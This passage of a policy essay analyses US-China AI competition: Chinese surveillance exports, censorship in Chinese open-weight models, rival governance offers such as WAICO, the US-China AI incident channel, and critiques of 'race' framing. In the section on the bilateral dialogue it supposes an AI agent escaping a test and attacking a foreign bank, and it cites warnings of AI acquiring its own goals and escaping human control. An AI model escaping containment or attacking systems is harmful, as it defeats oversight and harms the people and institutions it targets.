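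The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Zambian authorities find opposition bloggers, whom police then arrested. Huawei denied this. President Edward Lungu nevertheless lost the 2021 election by almost a million votes and left office. Surveillance can make opposition more dangerous without being enough to keep a ruler in power.

### The same cameras under different laws

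Serbia bought a Huawei surveillance system for Belgrade, with plans in 2019 for about 1,000 cameras at 800 locations. The country has a dominant ruling party and a press under heavy pressure, but it also has a data protection commissioner and active civil liberties groups. The commissioner found that the interior ministry's assessment of the system's effects on privacy did not meet legal requirements. The government twice proposed a law permitting biometric surveillance of public places, and withdrew it after protests in 2021 and 2022.

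Belgrade still has the cameras, and residents cannot easily verify what software the police run on the footage. But Serbia's government, which wanted facial recognition and had a Chinese supplier ready to provide it, could not get a law that openly allowed it, while Uganda's government did not need to seek such permission.

Wakabi sees the law as the main gap and finds that none of the 11 African countries has a legal framework that can balance security with citizens' rights. Changing suppliers would not fix this. Feldstein (2022) warns in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that open political systems are also adopting AI surveillance, with troubling effects on due process and free expression.

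Drexel is right that a technology can favor one kind of politics. A system that sends footage from every camera to a single police center, stores it and makes it searchable by face is more useful to an autocrat than an ordinary shop camera. But his description of Chinese smart cities as "surveillance architectures designed for authoritarian control" goes too far. The design favors whoever controls the command center, and German companies made 124 smart city deals between 2008 and 2021, compared with 158 for Chinese companies.

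### American companies and surveillance

American companies helped China build its surveillance state before Chinese companies began selling surveillance technology abroad. In a 2002 presentation that later leaked, a Cisco employee discussed the police network China was building and mentioned its aim of combating Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Cisco said the slide about Falun Gong only quoted Chinese officials. Thermo Fisher, a Massachusetts company, sold DNA-analysis equipment to the authorities in Xinjiang until 2019. In 2020 The New York Times reported that Intel and Nvidia chips ran a computing center in Urumqi that processed surveillance footage. Both companies said they had not known of any misuse.

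American language models also appear to have been used for Chinese surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help code a tool that would scan social media for calls to protest against China, apparently for Chinese security services. The tool itself seemed to run on a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone could download.

American companies have also supplied police elsewhere. In 2012 IBM agreed to upgrade the police command center in Davao, the Philippine city that Rodrigo Duterte's family governed. Three years earlier, Human Rights Watch had documented killings there by a death squad with links to local officials and police.

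Three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' trade data had announced restrictions on sales: IBM to certain kinds of government, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to any government. These restrictions don't explain why American exports leaned toward mature democracies, because they already did so before Microsoft announced the first restriction in 2018.

A larger American share of the market would therefore probably mean fewer sales to unstable autocracies, but mostly because of where American companies find customers. It would prevent repression only if the autocracies could not buy elsewhere. Israeli and South Korean companies already supply some African governments, and a government that loses a cheap supplier may pay more, wait or settle for a worse system. These obstacles may keep some people out of prison, but that is a much smaller benefit than the spread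 of freedom.

### Chinese language models abroad

Companies and individuals usually choose a language model without involving their government. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, so nobody can count all the users of these models, and the available figures cover only parts of the market.

OpenRouter, the service through which CEIAS reached the Chinese models it tested, measures its traffic in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chinese open-weight models handled about 1% of that traffic in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13% over the year. In February 2026 Chinese models overtook American ones on the service for the first time, with about 4.1 trillion tokens in a week against 2.9 trillion. These figures greatly overstate the Chinese share of all AI use, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and its figures exclude people who use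 ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek accounted for 56% of chatbot use in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. In Africa, people used DeepSeek two to four times as much as in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, but it has data from a very large number of computers.

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, Cuba or Russia, which explains these numbers more simply than a preference among autocracies for authoritarian AI. American sanctions and company policies have left much of those markets to DeepSeek, which is free and needs no foreign credit card. DeepSeek's popularity there does not show that users like its politics. To find out whether they do, the United States would have to let its companies into those markets.

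Elsewhere, users mostly give practical reasons. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Open weights also let a hospital or ministry run a model on its own machines, so patients' records or officials' drafts never go to a company in California or Hangzhou. A developer who built a product on downloaded weights can keep using them even if the supplier changes its prices or its government imposes sanctions.

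Developers can also choose a model for the languages it covers. AI Singapore, a national research program, develops a family of models called SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages, which American developers have often neglected. It built earlier versions on models from Google and Meta. In late 2025 it released one built on Qwen, which Alibaba had trained on 119 languages and dialects. AI Singapore added its own regional text, and the model can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Singapore restricts political speech in several ways, but its laws on the subject were in place long before Qwen existed.

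### Whether the models change what people believe

A surveillance system gives a government more power, whatever its citizens believe. A chatbot could spread a political system more subtly, by persuading its users. For that to happen, users must ask about politics, the model must give a slanted answer, and the users must believe and remember it.

Of the ways exported AI might carry a political system with it, only slanted answers are well documented. Some censorship remains in the weights of Chinese models when people download them, and it strongly affects answers about Taiwan. When CEIAS asked four Chinese models about various countries' policies on Taiwan, 71% of the answers to English questions and 95% of the answers to Mandarin questions substantially replaced the country's position with Beijing's. Qwen even began an answer about Taiwanese food by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable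 part of China.

A student in Nairobi may never ask a Chinese model about Taiwan, but a journalist or diplomat might, and CEIAS warns that these models are unreliable for analyzing foreign policy. The distortion is usually worse in Mandarin, which most users outside China do not write in. Tests in Swahili, Hindi or Indonesian would be more relevant to the countries where Chinese models are spreading.

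The tests of Chinese models described so far scored the models' answers but did not measure what users believed afterward. A person can read a biased answer without changing their opinion, so these tests provide no direct evidence of whether the political limits of Chinese models have changed opinions in any country that adopted them.

Research on other kinds of persuasion suggests that an effect is possible. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in December 2025, short conversations with chatbots changed political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers had told the chatbots to persuade people, whereas DeepSeek usually just responds to questions. In another experiment, political scientists showed Chinese government messages to people in 19 countries, many of whom then rated China's political and economic system more favorably.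 That experiment measured opinions right after people watched the messages, so it doesn't show whether the change would last through weeks of rival messages.

Researchers could test Chinese models more directly by giving several thousand people in, say, Kenya free access to either a Chinese or an American model, assigned at random, and surveying both groups about China, Taiwan and democracy before they start and a year later. The study should record how often people asked about politics, since a model that slants a third of its political answers will have little effect on someone who uses it only for homework and business letters. It should also include both people who read news from several sources and people who rely mostly on the chatbot, because the second group has fewer chances to notice a false answer.

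Such a study would still not cover how governments can retrain models whose weights they can download. A ministry of information could train Qwen or Llama to avoid criticism of its own president, much as Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove censorship. Citizens would then get their own government's politics from the model, whether it was built in China or the US.

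## Competing rules and institutions, and the countries that choose among them

A government that adopts foreign AI still has to decide which rules to apply to it, though the freedom versus control framing assumes that the country with the best technology will also supply the rules. China and the United States don't rely on technology alone to spread their rules, and offer other governments institutions, training and money along with their chips and models.

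### China's offer

Xi Jinping announced the principles in October 2023 as the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Chinese government expanded them into the 13 points of its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Most of the points concern development. China proposes to help poorer countries build data centers and networks, train engineers, and get access to data and open-source models. On safety, it wants governments to grade AI risks by severity, test systems, and make it possible to trace what a system has done. The plan is not binding and contains no request that other governments censor anything.

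Its principles include respect for national sovereignty but not freedom of expression. Under the more specific 2023 initiative, a country that supplies AI abroad should obey the buyer's laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order".

A government that censors its newspapers could use this wording to demand that foreign chatbots be censored too, and could treat an accurate answer about its prisons as interference. A democracy could also use it against a supplier whose chatbot slants answers about that democracy's foreign policy. Read literally, the clause counts against Chinese companies, since CEIAS found that their models replaced other countries' positions on Taiwan with Beijing's. Nobody is responsible for enforcing it, so its main effect is to give governments an argument for complaints like these.

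China has also pursued its ideas at the United Nations, where countries with little AI of their own have most of the votes. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on trustworthy AI by consensus, with China among the sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States supported. Both were easy to support because neither is binding. The American text put more weight on human rights, while the Chinese one called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, which reads like a complaint about US export controls.

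The most concrete part of the offer is a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai, and its stated purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and keep the technology "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no authority to inspect companies, make binding rules or penalize members. By early December the organization was less than five months old, too young to judge by its results.

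### Censorship, influence or access

Critics disagree about what Beijing wants. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama think it is trying to export anti-democratic values behind words such as "safety" and "public good". They connect this to China's long effort to shape technical standards and promote authoritarian ideas about internet governance. They want democracies to judge the action plan by how China treats speech at home.

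Vietnam gives this reading some support. In 2018, a year after China's Cybersecurity Law took effect, Vietnam passed a similar law. It requires internet companies to store data in the country and to remove content within 24 hours if the government objects to it. This shows that China's information model can spread. But Vietnam was already a one-party state that jailed its critics, and its law came before generative AI, at a time when China had no significant lead in the technology.

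*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a subtler way for censorship to spread to other countries. Chinese institutions treat political obedience as part of AI safety. A safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, includes a "content safety" category that covers territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. A ministry looking for a cheap, ready-made safety test could adopt this one, political questions included. But it could also remove those questions, and a health ministry in Jakarta, for example, has no use for questions about Xinjiang.

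Wong and Fedasiuk worry at least as much about business. If other countries adopt standards that Chinese companies already meet, those companies can sell there easily, while American companies face extra costs and political dilemmas. They concede that China's diplomacy may be more performance than substance, but think it would still earn Beijing goodwill. They advise Washington to help write the rules instead of staying away.

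Many governments have a simpler reason to sign up. They want access to AI and a say in how others govern it. At the Shanghai conference, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A government that can't buy enough chips may find a Chinese invitation attractive even if it objects to China's internet censorship.

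WAICO's work should eventually help show which of these readings is more accurate. Training courses and shared computing would fit the demand for access, while model tests that include political categories would be strong evidence for the critics.

### The American offer

On 23 July 2025, the day he signed the order on "woke AI", Trump signed another titled *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. A stack is everything a customer needs to run AI, sold together. Consortia of companies propose packages and name the countries they want to sell to. Each package must include chips and cloud services, systems for preparing data, AI models, security, and applications for uses such as medicine or farming. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments, and federal agencies can then support the winners with loans, guarantees, insurance and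 diplomatic help.

The order aims to have American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, so it rests on the same assumption that rules spread with products. But it doesn't define an American governance model, and Congress had passed no general AI law when Trump signed it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama describe states rushing to adopt their own rules, and a later Trump order that set up a task force to challenge some of those rules in court. In practice, the model the US offers other countries is mostly light regulation.

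The programme's conditions concern security. Every package has to comply with US export controls and rules about who may use the technology. Similar conditions have applied to the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. In 2024 its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment to secure a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to G42, on condition that the company met security and reporting requirements. The US government did not ask for the release of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist whom an Emirati court had sentenced to ten years in prison in 2018 over his social media posts.

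These conditions still allowed the use of Chinese models. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, which they had built on Alibaba's Qwen and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras.

Washington is no stricter about a country's politics when it pays for training. *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026) describes young people in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, learning digital skills in an American-sponsored course based on American technology. The army seized power in Burkina Faso in 2022. In Suzhou, trainees from Indonesia and Laos study industrial automation along with the Chinese perspective on AI.

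The Trump administration makes demands on behalf of American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to those companies. In a letter a month earlier announcing a 50% tariff on Brazil, he complained about Brazilian court orders against American social media platforms and the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro, the former president. Brazil's courts had temporarily blocked X in 2024 after it refused to ban several accounts. The tariff was American pressure over speech, though it is hard to separate from the interests of the companies and Bolsonaro.

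So neither offer requires a buyer to hold elections or to stop holding them. China does require governments not to recognize Taiwan, but as a condition of diplomatic relations in general.

The two countries differ more in their attitude to international rules. In September 2024 the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty that ties the technology to human rights and democracy. If widely ratified, it would come closer to exporting a political system than anything in the Trump administration's programme. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but the Trump administration declined to. That September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a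 scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against.

Staying outside leaves the United States free of rules it dislikes, but it also leaves China with fewer opponents when governments choose the wording.

### Europe's rules without Europe's models

The European Union (EU) is the best test of whether rules need a technical lead behind them, because its companies have never had one in generative AI. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens by their behavior, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in areas like hiring, credit and policing. It also requires the makers of general-purpose models to document them, and the makers of the most powerful ones to assess serious risks.

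Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls Europe's influence on other countries' rules the "Brussels effect" and describes two ways it happens. A company that wants European customers may find it cheaper to make one product that meets EU rules than to make several versions. A foreign government may also copy the law. Europe's privacy regulation, which took effect in 2018, has spread in both ways. More than 100 countries now have data protection laws, many with European features.

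China is among the countries that have borrowed from European privacy law. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has rules on consent, and on companies outside the country, that closely resemble Europe's, but the Communist Party kept its own police, courts and censors. This is evidence against the view that a country's politics spread with its rules, whether the rules pass from democracies to authoritarian states or the other way.

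Europe gets its influence from about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and companies follow its rules to keep selling to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in 2025, though Meta refused. China has more consumers, but customers elsewhere gain nothing from its content rules, whereas companies can easily apply documentation and safety tests everywhere.

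The AI Act has spread less than the privacy regulation so far. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 with no penalties for companies, and a Canadian bill with some European features died when Parliament's session ended that January. Within the EU, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and those duties had still not taken effect in late 2026.

The European model may also restrict freedom. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama object that EU law requires companies to reduce vaguely defined harms, such as "negative effects on society as a whole", which could push them to remove lawful opinions.

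### What three countries have put together

South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have each taken something from more than one supplier.

| Country | AI law | American elements | Chinese elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | In force since January 2026, with extra duties for "high-impact" systems | Nvidia agreed in 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips | Companies use Chinese open-weight models; regulators halted downloads of DeepSeek's app for two months in 2025 |
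| Kazakhstan | Signed in November 2025, with risk categories and banned uses | Announced a $2 billion agreement for Nvidia chips in 2025 | Founding member of WAICO |
| Vietnam | In force since March 2026, with risk categories | Nvidia agreed in 2024 to open a research center | Telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and a cybersecurity law that resembles China's |

All three laws follow Europe in treating riskier systems more strictly, but none is a copy. South Korea's does not ban any kind of AI outright, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, compared with €35 million or more under the EU's Act. A Korean company could easily pay that fine, so the law is a much weaker deterrent than the European one.

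South Korea has also tried to limit its dependence on the United States and China. Its government runs a contest to develop a national model, and in January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Officials wanted a model that Koreans had built themselves, and were concerned more with technical independence than with Qwen's answers about Taiwan.

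Kazakhstan fits the two-camp picture worst. It joined China's organization at the start, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised Beijing's leadership at the Shanghai conference. But it also buys American chips, and its law bans some of the same AI uses as the EU's. Its restrictions on speech don't come from China, the US or the EU. In January 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, the authorities shut down the internet for days while they suppressed protests.

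Chinese influence looks strongest in Vietnam, where the speech law and some of the equipment have Chinese roots. Yet Vietnam's AI law, written after Chinese models had become popular worldwide, uses risk categories, a European approach. A government can take its ideas about speech and product safety from different places.

Brazil may be heading the same way. Its Senate passed a bill in December 2024 whose duties for high-risk systems resemble the EU's, and the lower house was still debating it a year later. These countries are not a random sample, so they show that mixing is possible but not how common it is. Still, the EU seems to have had the most influence on these laws, when it should have had the least if technical leadership determined rules.

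### Washington and Beijing talk to each other

The two governments have also begun to talk directly about AI, although both still want to win. Their first official dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, had no publicly known follow-up session under Biden, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States treated them as a specialized channel for managing security risks.

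Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos model had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, which gave both countries a reason to worry about criminals and terrorists as well as each other. Fudan University analysts note that trade negotiators, rather than diplomats and scientists, now mainly coordinate the AI talks. They think this will bring export controls and model governance closer together. This arrangement also makes it easier for either side to trade safety promises for chips.

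In September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except in a few words:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
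| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | "for SI incidents" | "for AI incidents" |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement kept "AI". The difference probably means little, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. An AI agent that escapes from a test and attacks a foreign bank would presumably count, but a government might never use the channel to report a flaw that its own hackers hope to exploit.

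In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the Chinese side next hoped to agree on shared definitions of serious risk and involve more countries. It also wanted rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. These are demands for binding procedures, whereas Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

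Specialists in Washington have urged modest goals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the US-China dialogue as a negotiation and recommends frequent meetings between technical experts from key agencies. Experts who know one another would be more likely to believe each other's warnings. But these meetings depend on political goodwill, which either leader can withdraw.

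The November talks took place alongside new measures against China. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. The new limits also cover remote access to chips through foreign data centers, which Anthropic had wanted closed off. The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles in AI, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

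Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and says the technology must always remain under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

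The published Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions. If the leaders did agree to keep humans involved in them, that would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. Much would depend on how they defined involvement, since a commander who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is "involved" in the decision. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

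It is unclear whether the dialogue met. In October, Mao had declined to give a date for the session or say who would attend. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies.

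## Objections to the race and to the division into two camps

Kazakhstan joined China's AI organization while buying American chips, and Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Neither fits easily with the idea of a race between two camps. Critics of the freedom versus control framing doubt that there is only one race or that the world divides in two, and they suspect that people who promote the idea have a stake in it. Some also fear that racing will change the countries involved.

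### Whether the two countries want the same thing

In June 2026 Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described China's leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any mental task a person can, and "pilled" is slang for being converted to a belief. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), Chan argues that American labs are competing to reach AGI first, at a cost that could exceed a trillion dollars in 2027. China's government mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals, schools and public offices. It took a similar approach to computers and the internet, which it considered most valuable when everyone used them.

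China's policy documents mostly support this reading. The "AI+" initiative of August 2025, the main plan for AI in the economy, calls for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention AGI, but includes only a pledge to "explore development paths" for it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argued in The Wire China that China did not appear to be racing toward AGI. He also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's investigation, so the two sources are not independent.

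If Chan is right, the United States and China could each lead in different parts of AI, so a claim that one country will gain a lasting lead has to specify the field. Chan expects the United States to stay ahead in software, and China to innovate faster in robots, driverless vehicles and drones. China has the component makers and the factories, and every robot at work collects data for training the next one. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House and is now at MIT, gives the example of 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks. The United States built its 5G networks, but its security officials despaired at relying on hardware made elsewhere.

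Most of the evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In June the South China Morning Post described Chinese developers trying to catch up with American labs on AI that improves itself (Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). By November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects these statements and concludes that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in human-level AI but not yet in artificial superintelligence. Chan's phrase may still describe the government, but it describes the companies less accurately than it did.

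The Chinese government's view of AI risk may be changing too. In September, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable. Two months later the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has its own goals and threatens human survival. The article may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for a slowdown, but its publication suggests that the journal's editors see AI as more than a better machine tool.

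Investment is the strongest remaining evidence that the US and China are running different races. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and that Beijing had made no concerted attempt to bring the country's computing power under central control. Weeks later, Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on AI infrastructure nationwide, according to a list of headlines from ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US-China relations. But data centers spread across a country suit widespread use of AI at least as well as a race to AGI.

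China may also have different goals because it has fewer chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, American export controls have helped create the separate race, and Chinese labs might join the American one if they could get the hardware. Researchers could learn more from how those labs use their next large supply of chips than from rereading the AI+ plan.

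The thesis also doesn't show that only Americans think in terms of a race. Edelman considers the race "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in the United States, where he thinks politicians often use it to justify policies they want for other reasons. China's 2017 plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In July 2026 Xi used a speech in Shanghai to challenge American influence over the rules for AI, according to AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). John Rapley's *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (2026) still describes both countries as racing, with the United States running sprints and China a marathon.

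The thesis is also less reassuring than it seems. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can "monitor and steer". A government that wants control at home may gain more from mediocre AI in every office and police station than from a much better model in one laboratory.

### What a picture of two camps leaves out

People within each supposed camp disagree about basic strategy. Anthropic wants Washington to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". In China, some prominent scientists doubt the American approach of building ever larger language models. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, both think that real AGI must be able to act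 in the physical world.

Haiqing Yu calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism" in *China's Approach to AI* (2026). Nicholas Bequelin, a former regional director of Amnesty International who is now at Yale, finds "countless pockets of dissenting expression" on Chinese social media. In The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, he argues that the state tries to stop bursts of public anger from turning into a lasting memory of resistance, and that it has never aimed for total censorship, partly because scientific progress needs some openness.

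The most systematic account of the two-camp idea is He and Heeks's literature review, *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*. They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the phrase "AI cold war", discarded articles that used it in other senses, such as in business management, and kept 62 works published by 2024. They added policy documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks, then grouped the arguments by theme.

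Writers who accept the idea of an AI cold war start with its military uses. The same AI can serve a hospital or an army, and software is harder for governments to contain than missiles. The US Department of Defense has said that it wants "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and China's army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Some add an ideological argument, close to the freedom versus control framing, that the United States must lead in AI to prevail over autocracies.

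Critics in the review make three main complaints. They think Americans exaggerate China's abilities, as they once exaggerated the Soviet Union's with a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that proved fictional. They also think the story serves technology companies and defense contractors, and that it makes war more likely, hinders research collaboration and makes other governments feel they must choose a side. A smaller group accepts that some of the security worries are real but still rejects the cold war language.

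The review maps the arguments well, but it can't show how many experts hold each view, because He and Heeks do not count the two sides and a search for "AI cold war" misses people who write only of a "race". The phrase was also rare in scholarship. An earlier version of the review, Heeks and He's *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (2024), found it in 12 Google Scholar sources from 2019 and 24 from 2023.

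Later events have weakened the objection that the race is exaggerated more than they have weakened the others. One critic in the review pointed out that the United States had produced 61 notable machine learning models to China's 15, and an index of governments' readiness for AI ranked China 23rd in 2024. DeepSeek released R1 shortly afterward, and by late 2026 a Chinese company had the best open-weight model in the world. Overall, China still trails the United States by months.

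The objection about other countries has held up better. He and Heeks cite a 2021 study in which the European Union held about as many AI patents as China, and the rest of the world together held more than either. Patents are a poor guide to who can train a leading model, but He and Heeks also show that even close American allies such as Japan and South Korea were reluctant to fully support export controls on China, and that Southeast Asian governments hedged to different degrees over Huawei's 5G equipment. They found very little research on how poorer countries see the supposed cold war, although many of those countries now have AI strategies.

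The United States and China supply most of the chips and strong models, so even a government that refuses to take sides chooses from American and Chinese products. But the freedom versus control framing is a claim about what happens to the buyers, and the laws of South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam show that buyers do not divide into the same two camps.

### Who gains from talk of a race

American companies and lobby groups have used competition with China to argue against regulation for years. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), from a research group critical of the technology industry, found the argument in debates about antitrust law and data privacy, and in calls for more state support for AI. Its later *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists three proposals that met this objection: a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Transformer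 adds many examples, including these:

| Year | Who | What they did | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Warned the Senate that American firms could fall behind Chinese ones | Limits on technologies such as facial recognition |
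| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Paid for a website warning that a bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | California's SB 1047, which required safety tests of powerful models |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan | Copyright limits on training data, among other things |
| 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | Launched a political fund that raised over $100 million | The election of candidates who favor the industry's agenda |

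The table shows what companies argued, but not how much difference their arguments made. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, but the reason he gave was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later, despite the same warnings about China, he signed a milder law that requires big developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The companies also disagree about what the race requires, as Anthropic and Nvidia do over chip controls. Nvidia and the software company Oracle wanted to sell chips and data center services worldwide and were very unhappy with the Biden administration's limits. Because the race can so easily be used to justify opposite policies, it cannot be the real reason for both.

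Someone's motive does not make their argument false, however. The two can be judged separately in *Democratic vs. Authoritarian AI Models*, a December 2024 brief from the American Edge Project, a lobby group that Meta funds. The brief put questions on six political subjects to three Chinese and three American models, including Meta's Llama. It recommends "light-touch" regulation and warns against restricting exports of American models, especially open ones. Both recommendations suited Meta, which was then the leading American publisher of open-weight models.

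The brief makes three claims that deserve different verdicts:

- **Chinese models censor.** This is correct. Tencent's Hunyuan refused to discuss the Tiananmen massacre and later claimed that nobody had died. Pan and Xu, who had nothing to sell, found the same pattern with 145 topics and thousands of answers.
- **American models answer openly.** This is only partly correct. The American Edge Project chose subjects likely to reveal censorship, and all six concerned China at least in part. It did not ask for a protest flyer against Xi or the Thai king, which the Oversight Board found that some American models refuse to write.
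- **The United States should therefore regulate lightly.** This does not follow. A safety test like those in SB 1047 would have checked whether a model could cause a disaster, and would have had no effect on what it wrote about Tiananmen.

The China argument against regulation therefore depends on whether a particular rule would erase much of the American lead. If a safety test delayed every American release by two weeks without slowing research, the lead over the best Chinese model, recently about 13 weeks, would shrink to about 11 and stay there, because the delays would not accumulate. A rule that slowed research would shrink the lead further, because the loss would grow every year. *Regulate or Compete?* concludes that the American lead and the risks of AI are both large enough to justify guardrails, even if those guardrails hold back some innovation.

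A speaker's stake in a claim matters much more when nobody else can check it. Anyone can ask Hunyuan about Tiananmen, but the officials whom Altman told in 2017 about China's "AGI Manhattan Project" had to rely largely on his word. One of them eventually concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

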